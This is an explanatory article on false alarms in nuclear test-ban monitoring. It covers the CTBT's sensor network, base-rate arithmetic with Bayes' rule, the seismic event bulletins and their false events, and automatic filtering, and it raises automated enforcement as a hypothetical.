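# False alarms in arms control monitoring: rare violations, nuclear test detection and automated enforcement

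## The nuclear test ban and its monitoring network

Arms control treaties limit weapons or forbid states to test and use them, and monitoring is the technical work of checking whether states comply. A monitoring system can miss a real violation, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging an innocent event as a possible violation. Because violations are rare and innocent events are common, even an accurate system may flag mostly innocent events. An automated enforcer would have the same problem if it were an AI system that judged compliance from monitoring data and triggered penalties the parties had agreed on beforehand.

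Much of the public evidence on the problem comes from the worldwide network of sensors that operates under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996. Since 2000, a data centre in Vienna has published lists of what the sensors record.

### What the treaty bans, and why it is not in force

Earlier agreements allowed some nuclear tests. A 1963 treaty banned them in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.) The CTBT bans tests of any size. Under Article I, which appears in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), each party promises never to conduct a nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion". President Clinton at first considered a treaty of limited duration that would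 have allowed small explosions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2008 briefing for members of Congress. Only in 1995 did he choose a ban on explosions of any size, with no end date.

Article I does not define an explosion. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) all take the term to mean a test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks by the director of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group that supports the treaty. On that reading, even a test with the energy of a few kilograms of TNT breaks the ban, although distant sensors are unlikely to detect it.

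The treaty has wide support but has not entered into force. In July 2026 the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs the monitoring, counted 188 signatories and 179 ratifications after Tonga ratified. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 particular states have all ratified it. The negotiators chose the states that had taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having power or research reactors. Nine of these 44 ratifications are missing. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

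Strictly speaking, then, no state can breach the treaty yet, because it is not binding law. "Violation" is still the convenient word for the kind of nuclear explosion Article I forbids.

The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium that October, and successive presidents kept it going even after the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. In October 2025 President Trump directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear at the time. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, that it does so in many ways, and that some listeners thought the order concerned missiles. A year later the government had still not said plainly whether explosive tests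 would resume, according to *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi about a large chemical explosion that American officials set off under the Nevada desert.

When Russia revoked its ratification of the treaty, it gave assurances that it would not test as long as the United States did not, and its representative to the atomic energy agency repeated in November 2026 that Moscow would answer any test with proportionate countermeasures (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). China's position is less clear. It has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and like Russia, it denies testing. American officials accuse both countries of very low-yield tests, but the Arms Control Association notes that no independent party has confirmed the accusations. Washington and Beijing have also talked informally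 about visits to each other's nuclear sites. One source for Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* said the Chinese side raised the idea first and thought the American side was open to including test sites.

### The sensors

The International Monitoring System, or IMS, uses four technologies. The planned numbers below come from the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. The certified numbers for the first four rows, as of August 2025, come from Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, a conference poster by staff of the organisation. (Certification is its confirmation that a facility meets the technical requirements.)

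| Type of facility | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves through the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Waves through the ground | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Air pressure waves too low in pitch for human hearing | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations and laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 + 16 | about 87 |

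The last figure, 87, is the total number of certified facilities minus the 220 certified wave-recording stations. The CTBTO put that total at 307 of 337 in both February and July 2026. At most sixteen of the 307 are laboratories, so at least 291 of the 321 stations are certified.

Primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously. Auxiliary stations send theirs on request, mainly to refine the analysis of events the primary stations have already detected. Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough because sound can travel across whole oceans. Six of them use underwater microphones, and the other five are on land, where seismometers detect ocean sound when it reaches the coast.

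Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound records give the time and place of an event within minutes or hours, and often a good indication of whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. They cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion makes much the same waves. Radioactive debris can confirm that it was nuclear, but the debris has to escape from the ground and drift to a station. That may take days or may not happen at all, and by the time any debris arrives, the wind has made its source harder to locate.

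### Who analyses and who judges

Raw data go to the CTBTO's International Data Centre (IDC), where software looks for signals and analysts check the results. Events that pass an analyst's inspection and meet certain minimum criteria go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which lists their time, location and magnitude. The bulletin is due within ten days of the events, according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre marks the 100,000th event*. The centre took from February 2000 to July 2004 to reach its 100,000th event. With more stations running, it now records that many in about three years. Villagrán and colleagues count between 34,000 and 39,000 events in a normal year since 2009, and close to 800,000 from 2001 to 2024.

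Almost all of these are earthquakes, so the yearly total varies with seismic activity. In 2011 it rose to nearly 45,000, largely because of the Tōhoku earthquake off Japan and its aftershocks. The total also depends on the centre's rules for what counts as an event. Other seismic networks list more small events, and Villagrán and colleagues attribute the difference to those rules and to the spacing of the stations.

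The states that are parties to the treaty, not the IDC, decide whether anyone has cheated. The treaty's Protocol, which sets out the technical arrangements and is among the documents in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, reserves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to them. The centre gives every state equal access to all the data, raw and processed, and sorts events by agreed criteria. A government can also ask the centre to apply that government's own sorting criteria to the bulletins, or to provide expert help in identifying the source of a particular event. The result of such help counts as the requesting government's product, though every other party may see it.

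This arrangement keeps an international office from having to accuse one of its own members. It also means that no single body sets the standard of proof, so one government may legitimately call an event suspicious while another, using the same records, calls it an earthquake.

### Magnitude, yield and the detection limit

Seismologists measure the size of an event by its magnitude and the energy of an explosion by its yield. Magnitude is logarithmic, so each whole step up means ground motion ten times larger. Two of its several versions matter for the test ban. Body-wave magnitude (mb) is measured from waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from waves that travel along its surface.

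Yield can be estimated from magnitude by a rule of thumb. A one-kiloton explosion packed tightly in hard rock gives a body-wave magnitude of roughly 4 to 4.5. A Hiroshima-sized bomb, about 15 kilotons, would give around 5 in the same rock, and 150 kilotons comes close to 6. An increase of one magnitude unit corresponds to about a twentyfold increase in yield. Soft or dry ground transmits less of the energy, and a resulting error of half a magnitude unit puts the yield estimate off by a factor of four or more.

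The network's design goal is usually given as detecting explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, provided nobody has tried to muffle them. In February 2026, the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said that the network can now detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more (CTBTO, 2026). This improvement is smaller than it sounds, because halving the yield lowers the seismic magnitude by only about a quarter of a unit.

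Floyd's 500-tonne figure is a single round number for the whole world, although the detection limit (the smallest signal the network can pick up) depends on how near the stations are and how noisy the ground is. He gave no probability of success at that level. His figure was also for identifying events consistent with a nuclear test, which is harder than registering that something happened. In the same statement, he confirmed that the network had picked up two events in western China on 22 June 2020 that were far below the 500-tonne level, and that their cause could not be assessed with confidence from those data alone.

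The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but they can be reliably identified only at yields of some hundreds of tonnes or more. Whether this gap matters depends partly on what a state could learn militarily from a test that small. The Congressional Research Service uses "monitoring" for the technical capability and "verification" for whether that capability is adequate for security. People can agree about monitoring and still disagree about verification, as American senators did in 1999.

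### The vocabulary of error

A shop with an electronic gate at the exit has the same problem on a smaller scale. A few of the customers who leave are carrying something they have not paid for. Their share of all the customers who leave is the base rate, which would be the same if the shop had no gate.

The detection probability is the chance that the gate beeps when a thief goes through. A false alarm is a beep at an honest customer, perhaps because the cashier forgot to take off a tag, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that an honest customer sets off the gate. A missed violation is a thief who gets away, including one who sets off the gate but talks his way past the guard. The shop can adjust the threshold, which is how strong a signal has to be before the gate beeps. Lowering the threshold catches more thieves but also stops more honest customers. Thieves who know about the gate may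 line their bags with foil.

When the gate beeps, the guard wants to know how likely it is that this customer is a thief. Bayes' rule calculates this from the detection probability, the false-alarm rate and the share of customers who are thieves.

Monitoring the test ban means picking out nuclear explosions from other seismic events. Floyd told the United Nations General Assembly in 2026 that there had been fewer than twelve nuclear tests in the past three decades, The Korea Times reports. Compared with more than 34,000 reviewed events a year, that is a very low base rate. But the count leaves out any secret test that the network missed, so anyone who suspects a particular government of cheating will also dispute the base rate, and the bulletins cannot settle that argument.

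### From signal to accusation

Monitoring data usually goes through several stages before it leads to an accusation. Software first detects signals at individual stations and groups those that could share a source into events, sometimes wrongly. Analysts then correct or discard these events. Next, automatic event screening sets aside reviewed events that are consistent with natural or non-nuclear causes.

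If an event still looks suspicious, governments want a second check of a different kind, such as a test for radioactive gas in the air, an explanation from the country concerned, or a site visit by international inspectors. The treaty provides for such visits only after it enters into force. A government then has to decide whether its evidence, including its own intelligence, is enough to accuse another state publicly. The United States made that decision in early 2026, when it alleged that the June 2020 event had been a Chinese nuclear test.

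## The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a state carries out one secret nuclear test a year, and the test is one of 36,000 events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, a typical total for a recent year. The other 35,999 events are innocent. A detector with a 95% detection probability and a 1% false-alarm rate examines every event. Both percentages are invented, but most people would call such a detector good.

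### Bayes' rule by counting

One per cent of 35,999 is about 360, so the detector raises roughly one false alarm a day. It also has a 95% chance of flagging the test, which adds 0.95 true alarms in an average year. Of about 361 alarms, then, 0.95 are true, which is 0.26%, or one in 380.

Bayes' rule does the same count for any set of numbers. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection probability and q for the false-alarm rate:

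share of alarms that are true = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × q)

The numerator is the true alarms as a fraction of all events, and the denominator adds the false ones. With b at 1 in 36,000, false alarms far outnumber true ones. Raising d from 95% to 100% lifts the share of alarms that are true only from 0.26% to 0.28%, while halving q nearly doubles that share. For an alarm to have an even chance of being true, the detector could raise only 0.95 false alarms a year, which requires a false-alarm rate of about 2.6 in 100,000, some 380 times lower than the one assumed here.

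People usually get this calculation wrong. *The Base Rate Fallacy* (Stallings, 2014) describes a study in which people were asked about a disease that affects 1% of the population and a test that is right 87% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. When asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive is well, most people said 13%, but the correct answer is 94%. They had confused the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that a healthy person tests positive, with the share of alarms that are false. Many physicians made the same kind of mistake.

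Police in Cardiff had this problem in 2017, when they used face-recognition cameras to scan about 170,000 football fans. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software flagged 2,470 people and was wrong about 2,297 of them. The false-alarm rate was about 1.4%, close to the invented detector's, and 7% of the alarms were true. That share was higher than the invented detector's 0.26% because the police were looking for something less rare, with at least one fan in a thousand on their list.

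### Bayes' rule in odds

The same count gives a second form of the rule that is easier to use in an argument. The number of true alarms is the number of events times b × d, and the number of false alarms is the number of events times (1 − b) × q. Divide the first by the second and the number of events cancels, which leaves

odds after the alarm = b ÷ (1 − b) × d ÷ q

The first fraction is the prior odds, the odds that an event was a test before anyone looked at the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an alarm is if the event was a test than if it was innocent. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 35,999 and the likelihood ratio is 95 (0.95 divided by 0.01). The posterior odds, the odds after the alarm, are therefore 95 to 35,999, or about 1 to 379, as before.

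This form separates disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about the prior odds. Seismologists can estimate the likelihood ratio from records of past explosions and earthquakes. The prior odds depend on how often one thinks states cheat, so two governments that accept the same likelihood ratio can still reach very different conclusions.

The same arithmetic applies to events that do not set off the alarm. For each of these, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.99, or about one twentieth, and the odds that the event was a test drop to around 1 in 700,000. But there are more than 35,000 such events, so the chance that the year's one test is among them is still 5%.

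### Axelsson's analysis of computer intrusion

The closest worked-out parallel is in computer security, where software scans activity logs for signs of a break-in. In the 2000 journal article *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small office network that each day writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. That gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000, close to the running example's 2.8 in 100,000, so his results apply here almost unchanged.

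With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms in Axelsson's intrusion-detection example are true. If the detection probability falls to 70%, which he thought more realistic, the share is still 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, even a perfect detector's alarms are true only about 2% of the time. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that its ability to detect intruders matters much less.

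He then compared his requirement with published trials of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, and some of those also failed to reach 70% detection. The best results came from software that looks for the known signatures of particular attacks. These came close to meeting his requirement, but he did not fully trust them. In the largest trial, which the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored, detection rates fell sharply when the testers introduced unfamiliar kinds of attack. False-alarm rates held steady, but Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had not varied the innocent traffic. A treaty monitor could underestimate its false-alarm rate in the same way by testing its detector on the same sort of earthquakes it had used to build it.

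He admitted that his base rate was an assumption. Measurements came later, when Yang, Chen and colleagues collected the alerts at one working security centre for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, according to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). Another 27% were attempted attacks that failed. The largest group, 49%, correctly matched activity that turned out to have an ordinary business reason.

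That last group is probably the most instructive for arms control. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 security practitioners, who attributed most of their false positives to such "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected what it was built to detect but the activity was legitimate. Similarly, a mine blast that a seismic network correctly identifies as an explosion is still a false alarm if it leads someone to suspect a nuclear test. A more sensitive instrument will not eliminate such alarms, because the detection was correct.

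### Many tests, one false accusation

So far the question has been how far to believe an alarm. The members of a treaty may care more about whether the system will ever accuse an innocent state. Let q now be the chance of a false alarm in any single test, whatever the unit of testing is. An innocent party gets through one test with probability 1 − q, and through n independent tests with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

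1 − (1 − q)^n

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, uses the same formula for the mass screening of people and notes that for small q it is close to 1 − e^(−nq). The chance of at least one false alarm then depends on the product nq, the expected number of false alarms. When nq reaches 1, that chance is about 63%.

Suppose that a system judges each party to a treaty once a year and wrongly accuses an innocent one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance that it has made at least one false accusation grows like this:

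| Innocent parties | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 180 | 16% | 83% | 99.5% |

For a treaty with about as many parties as have ratified the CTBT, a false accusation within ten years is likely, even though a single government might find the risk in its own row acceptable. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per party per year is also a demanding standard. With 180 parties, it allows 0.18 false alarms a year across 36,000 events, or 5 per million events. That is about a fifth of the rate at which an alarm is as likely to be real as false.

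Adding stations can increase or reduce the chance of a false alarm. If any one station could raise an alarm by itself, and each did so wrongly on one day in 10,000, one station would have a 3.6% chance of a false alarm in a year and fifty would have an 84% chance. Requiring several stations to agree reduces the chance, in theory by an enormous factor. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), a search for small events near North Korea's test site, puts the probability that stray detections at three stations combine into a false event at about 3 in 10 trillion.

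Numbers like that need care for two reasons. One is that a network usually accepts any sufficient group of stations, and fifty stations contain 19,600 different groups of three. Pollanen gives the example of a screening system that checks 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person matches with a probability of 0.5%. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10^35, but if any 15 matches are enough, the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

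The other reason is that the calculation for North Korea treats false detections as random in time and independent across stations. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) describes how the automatic event lists used for test-ban monitoring contain false events, many of which analysts rule out. This does not directly contradict the calculation, because the two works deal with different processing methods. Still, multiplying small probabilities together is justified only when there is good reason to think that the errors are unrelated.

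The effect of correlated errors depends on which errors are correlated. If the stations behind a single verdict tend to err together, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and q is higher than the multiplication gives. If verdicts on different parties or events tend to be wrong together, q can stay the same while the false alarms cluster. In the extreme case, one software fault causes every false accusation in the table. The chance of a bad year among 180 parties then falls from 16% to 0.1%, but in that year the system accuses all 180. The long-run average is still 0.18 false accusations a year. As this case shows, when q is fixed, positive dependence between individuals makes at least one false alert less likely than the formula gives, not more likely, as Pollanen writes.

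Innocent events also cluster. In 2011, the year of the Tōhoku earthquake and its aftershocks, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have raised about 90 more false alarms than in the running example, many of them close together in time and place.

### What a mostly false alarm is worth

A test can be useful even when most of its alarms are false, though Stallings reports that many of the physicians who had guessed wrong protested that clinical tests were pointless if the arithmetic was right. The detector in the running example cuts 36,000 events to about 361 and has a 95% chance of keeping the one that matters. An analyst can look closely at one event a day.

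A detector with the same 95% detection probability but a lower false-alarm rate, just under 1 in 1,000, has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. An alarm from it raises the odds of a nuclear test a thousandfold, from about 1 in 36,000 to about 1 in 36. The detector still raises about 34 false alarms a year, and about 97% of its alarms are false, but after an alarm, a follow-up check needs to provide much less evidence to confirm a nuclear test.

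Whether that is enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Most fire alarms are false too, as Scientific American points out, and people tolerate them because ten minutes outside is a small inconvenience compared with the danger of a fire. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that in computer security, acting on every signal gets expensive when violators are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Axelsson was more pessimistic. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that people lose faith in an alarm system long before 99% of its alarms are false, and that even 50% may be too many, though he had no experiments on security staff to draw on.

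Assigning a loss to each kind of error puts the trade-off in numbers. Koermer, Carmichael and Williams (2024), working at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, do this in *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring*. Their method starts with a prior probability for each category of event, such as explosion, shallow earthquake or deep earthquake, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then uses a table that gives a loss for each combination of verdict and true category, and picks the verdict with the smallest expected loss. Koermer and colleagues call the losses "unavoidably subjective".

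With the running example's odds of 1 to 379, acting on an alarm makes sense if missing a test would do more than 379 times as much harm as acting against an innocent event. That is easy to believe when acting takes an analyst an afternoon, but much harder when it means imposing economic sanctions.

### Which base rate?

This calculation depends on the base rate of nuclear tests, which nobody knows. Floyd's count of fewer than twelve tests in three decades is less than 0.4 a year, which would make about 0.1% of alarms or fewer true. If states hid ten tests a year, the share would be 2.6%. At least 97 in 100 alarms would be false under either assumption, so the main conclusion holds.

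It is less reliable when applied to a particular event. An earthquake under the Pacific and a tremor beside a nuclear test site have different prior odds, and the worldwide average describes neither well. Doctors often face the same problem. Scientific American notes that a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever belongs to a group in which the disease is far more common than in the general public, so a positive result means more.

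A seismic event belongs to many groups, each with its own base rate. It can be counted among all the seismic events in the world that year, those in western China, those within some distance of a test site, or the shallow ones near the test site of a state that other governments already suspect. Choosing among these groups is what philosophers call the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a man called Alfred at a rodeo where 99% of the crowd got in without paying. Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and only 10% of the former Boy Scouts there failed to pay. He is also Canadian, and 33% of the Canadians there failed to pay. No one else there is both Canadian and a former Boy Scout, so there are no data on the group that fits him best.

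The choice of base rate can decide whether an analyst concludes that an event was a nuclear test. Suppose an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. An analyst who starts from the worldwide base rate of 1 in 36,000 gets a 2.7% probability that the event was a test. A second analyst, who thinks that 1 in 100 unexplained events at this particular site is a test, gets 91% from the same alarm. Both calculations are correct, but the second analyst has to avoid using the location twice, first to pick the base rate and again as evidence about the event.

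The difficulty remains even if the base rate is treated as a matter of personal judgement. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it arise for every major account of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about large sets of predictions. If two models disagree about many cases, the outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong, and its makers can correct it. Seismologists could do this for earthquakes and mine blasts, which they record in large numbers and can often identify eventually. For hidden nuclear tests, they would have almost no confirmed outcomes to check against. An accusation also concerns a single event, and Roth and Tolbert think the problem remains for single cases.

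## Building events from signals, and the false events this creates

Automatic systems such as the IDC's usually search each station's record for signals and then combine signals from several stations into events, as Slinkard, Ballard and colleagues (2015) explain in *Improved Bulletin Generation Using an Iterative Processing Framework*.

An error in either step can cause the software to combine unrelated signals into a false event, meaning one that never happened. An earthquake that someone flags as a possible nuclear test is a false alarm but not a false event, because the earthquake did happen.

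### Detecting a signal at one station

The ground is never completely still, so the software needs a rule for telling a signal from the background. The most popular rule, according to *Adaptive Microseismic Event Detection* (2012), compares the average energy in a short stretch of the record with the average in a longer one:

ratio = short-term average ÷ long-term average

An arriving wave raises the short-term average at once and the long-term average only slowly, so the ratio of the first to the second jumps. When the ratio passes a threshold, the software records a detection and its time. Because the rule uses a ratio, a station on noisy ground does not trigger constantly. In *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov searched for small events near North Korea's test site using a short window of 0.8 seconds and a threshold of 3.5. They applied the ratio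 to a measure of how closely the record resembles past events, rather than to the energy itself.

Many primary stations are arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. A wave reaches the sensors at slightly different times, and the software uses these differences to estimate the wave's direction and its slowness (the inverse of its apparent speed across the array). The slowness gives a rough idea of how far the wave has travelled.

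Some unwanted detections are random fluctuations that pass the threshold, but many are not random. In infrasound data, surf, waterfalls, dams and gas flares repeatedly set off detections, as Arora and Mialle (2015) describe in *Global Infrasound Association Based on Probabilistic Clutter Categorization*. These sources are real but too local or too diffuse to form events.

### Joining signals into an event

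Seismologists know roughly how long a wave takes to travel from any point on Earth to any station. The software can pick a point, subtract the travel time from each station's arrival time, and get the time when a source there would have gone off. If three or more stations give nearly the same time, the point is a candidate for an event. *A new method for producing automated seismic bulletins* (2015), from the American laboratory Sandia, describes a method that does this on a grid of points. The method scores each point by how well the observations fit, accepts the best one, and then attaches every other arrival consistent with an event there. The IDC's program, Global Association, also checks whether the direction and slowness of each arrival fit the candidate event.

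Almost any detection could belong to many possible events in different parts of the world, so the software has to choose between them. Suppose that a station in Africa records a small Mediterranean earthquake, a station in Antarctica records another in the South Atlantic, and a station in Asia records a late wave from an earlier Pacific earthquake, which the software mistakes for a first arrival. All three signals are real, but if their times happen to fit a single event in the Indian Ocean, the software may list a false event there.

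Agreement between arrival times is weaker evidence of a real event than it seems, because the software can move the location until the times agree. According to *Spatio-temporal evolution of low-magnitude seismicity* (2026), even three or more arrivals within two seconds of their average do not guarantee a reliable event. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues examined a sample of 10,000 automatic events. Arrival times matched the predictions slightly better for events with no match in the analysts' list than for confirmed ones. This is probably because false events have few arrivals, and the software can find a location that fits almost any small set of arrivals.

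### Three in ten trillion, or 58%?

Cohen and colleagues took 587,407 events from the IDC's first automatic list, covering October 2013 to November 2023. About 58% of them had no match among the events analysts accepted. This is hard to reconcile with the probability of 3 in 10 trillion that Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov calculated for a false event at three stations.

Part of the gap comes from what the small number measures. Kitov and colleagues consider a single window of six seconds and assume that each of three stations makes one stray detection a day, at a random time. The chance that a given station's detection falls in the window is 6 ÷ 86,400, or about 7 in 100,000, and the cube of that is about 3 in 10 trillion. But a day has 14,400 such windows, and they say that they leave out the 19,600 possible groups of three stations. Their own processing allows each station 60 to 150 false detections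 a day. With 100 a day, the probability for one window and one group goes up by a factor of 100³, or a million, and the expected number of chance agreements per day is

3.3 × 10⁻¹³ × 10⁶ × 14,400 × 19,600 ≈ 95

The figure of 95 is for one location, before any check on direction or slowness. The automatic list had about 93 unmatched events a day for the whole world. The two numbers are close only by coincidence, since the direction checks would lower the 95 and counting the many other locations would raise it. Still, chance is clearly a much larger source of false events than one would expect from the figure of 3 in 10 trillion.

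The rest of the gap comes from assuming that stray detections are independent, which isn't true of real signals assigned to the wrong event. A large earthquake sends several kinds of wave to stations all over the world within minutes, and its aftershocks send more, so there are many more ways to combine signals wrongly. Kitov and colleagues tuned their search to produce about one false event a month. It produced three on the day of the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake and one on each of the next two days. They could reject these easily because the implied magnitudes were far too high for a small event at the test site. These figures do not show how much of the 58% comes from chance agreement and how much from real signals assigned to the wrong event, but a false-event rate calculated from random noise alone will be too low, especially after a large earthquake.

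### Evidence from silent stations

Global Association uses data only from stations that detected something. Analysts also check the stations that detected nothing, because if a station should have recorded an event but did not, that is evidence that the event never happened.

*Application of detection probabilities in the IDC global phase association process* (2011), by NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation that operates seismic arrays, describes a way to calculate whether the right stations detected a candidate event. The method assumes that the event is real and correctly located, and estimates its magnitude from which stations detected it and which did not. It then uses past events in the same region to calculate each station's chance of recording an event of that size. One candidate in north-west Africa had four detecting stations, three of which had almost no chance of recording it.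 Station TORD had a 98% chance but detected nothing, and 22 stations were better placed to record the event than the third-best of the four. NORSAR called the event clearly false, and the analysts had not accepted it.

TORD would miss a real event of this kind 2% of the time, but it would almost always be silent if nothing had happened. Its silence therefore cuts the odds that the event was real by a factor of about fifty.

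Simpler rules work where a few stations contribute to most events. The stations WRA and ASAR contribute to almost every reviewed event in Australia, so an Australian event without them is probably false if both were running, according to *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026).

NORSAR uses a continuous record of each station's noise level to check whether the station was running. A station can also seem silent because the software missed its signal or assigned it to another event. *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, a 2025 conference poster by Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, reports many real events with suspicious silences that disappeared once analysts had corrected the list of arrivals.

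### What the analysts do

The IDC issues three automatic lists, SEL1, SEL2 and SEL3, about one, four and six hours after the data come in. Each uses more data than the one before. Analysts start from SEL3, according to Qorbani, Wang and colleagues in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*. They correct arrival times, relabel waves, add signals the software overlooked, and discard events they cannot support. Then they search for events the software missed and check the results. Accepted events go into the Late Event Bulletin. Those detected by at least three primary stations and with enough total weight of evidence also go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

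Between June 1999 and May 2023, the software produced 1.27 million SEL3 events. The Late Event Bulletin for the same period has 945,000 events and the Reviewed Event Bulletin 760,000. The difference between the SEL3 and Late Event Bulletin totals understates how many automatic events analysts discarded, because analysts also add events of their own. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, put the added share at 17% to 21%. If that held throughout, only 750,000 to 780,000 of the Late Event Bulletin's events began as automatic ones, and about 40% of the SEL3 events were wrong or too weak to keep. The unmatched share of SEL1 is higher, as one would expect, because the software makes that list within an hour from less data.

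For the test ban, missed events are more worrying than false ones. Most of the missed events that analysts add are below magnitude 4, as a small secret test would be. Magnitude 4 corresponds to an explosion of a few hundred tonnes in hard rock.

The three-station rule also excludes some real small events. It exists because the IDC found that events built on fewer stations were too often wrong. Kitov and colleagues list 28 small events that analysts found in and around North Korea's test site between 2016 and 2021, most of them aftershocks of its explosions. Ten of the 28 had usable signals from only one or two stations. Analysts can keep such events in the Late Event Bulletin, but the official bulletin leaves them out.

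This work is slow, and SEL3 lists about 145 events a day. *International Data Centre* (2012), which compares the analysts' bulletin with one made by waveform matching, reports that analysts spend at least half their working time looking for a third station and checking alternative solutions for the smallest events. Qorbani and colleagues write that the number of events has grown much faster than the number of analysts, and that at least 20% of the workload is more than the unit can handle, so it often needs two outside helpers. Once the treaty enters into force, the deadline for the bulletin will drop from ten days to two.

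### Filtering out false events automatically

A filter that removed false events before the analysts saw them would save much of this time. Cohen and colleagues built several such filters and trained them to predict whether an event on the SEL1 list would have a match in the Late Event Bulletin. A match had to lie within 5 degrees and 60 seconds of the SEL1 event and share arrivals from at least two stations with it. By this standard, 41.6% of the events were valid. They kept the last year of data, 61,658 events, for testing.

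Researchers estimated the chance that each of 45 primary stations would record an event of a given location, depth and magnitude. They then scored each candidate event by how well its detections, missed detections, arrival times and amplitudes matched those expected from a real event. The method did not require a model of false events, which helped because false events have no physics of their own to model.

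Cohen and colleagues set each filter to keep 95% of the valid events and measured the share of invalid ones it rejected. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) that used only the depth, the magnitude and the number of contributing stations rejected 30%. Adding the fit of arrival times and amplitudes raised this to 35%, and adding the pattern of which stations did and didn't detect the event raised it to 59%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did best, rejecting 72% when given the same scores and each station's raw record of whether it detected the event.

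Of 1,000 automatic events, 416 would be valid and 584 invalid. The best filter would keep 395 of the valid events and 165 of the invalid ones, raising the valid share from about 42% to about 70%. (This assumes that the test year had the same valid share as the whole decade.) The filter's likelihood ratio is only 0.95 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.4. The invented nuclear-test detector had a likelihood ratio of 95, yet fewer than 0.3% of its alarms were true. The valid share is so much higher for the filter because almost half of the events it examines are already valid. If only 1 in 36,000 were valid, the same filter would raise the share to about 1 in 11,000.

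The labels are also imperfect. Analysts sometimes split or move an event instead of rejecting it, according to *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, a companion paper, so some "invalid" events were probably real ones that the software had badly misplaced. Analysts also don't always agree with each other. For three days in September 2024, the CTBTO had a second bulletin made independently. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues report in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* that the regular bulletin contained 215 of the second bulletin's 238 events, plus 36 that the second bulletin lacked. The match was much closer at magnitude 4 and above, at 61 of 63 events.

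The 2025 poster gives the trade-off at four settings. The last two columns follow from its figures and a valid share of 42%.

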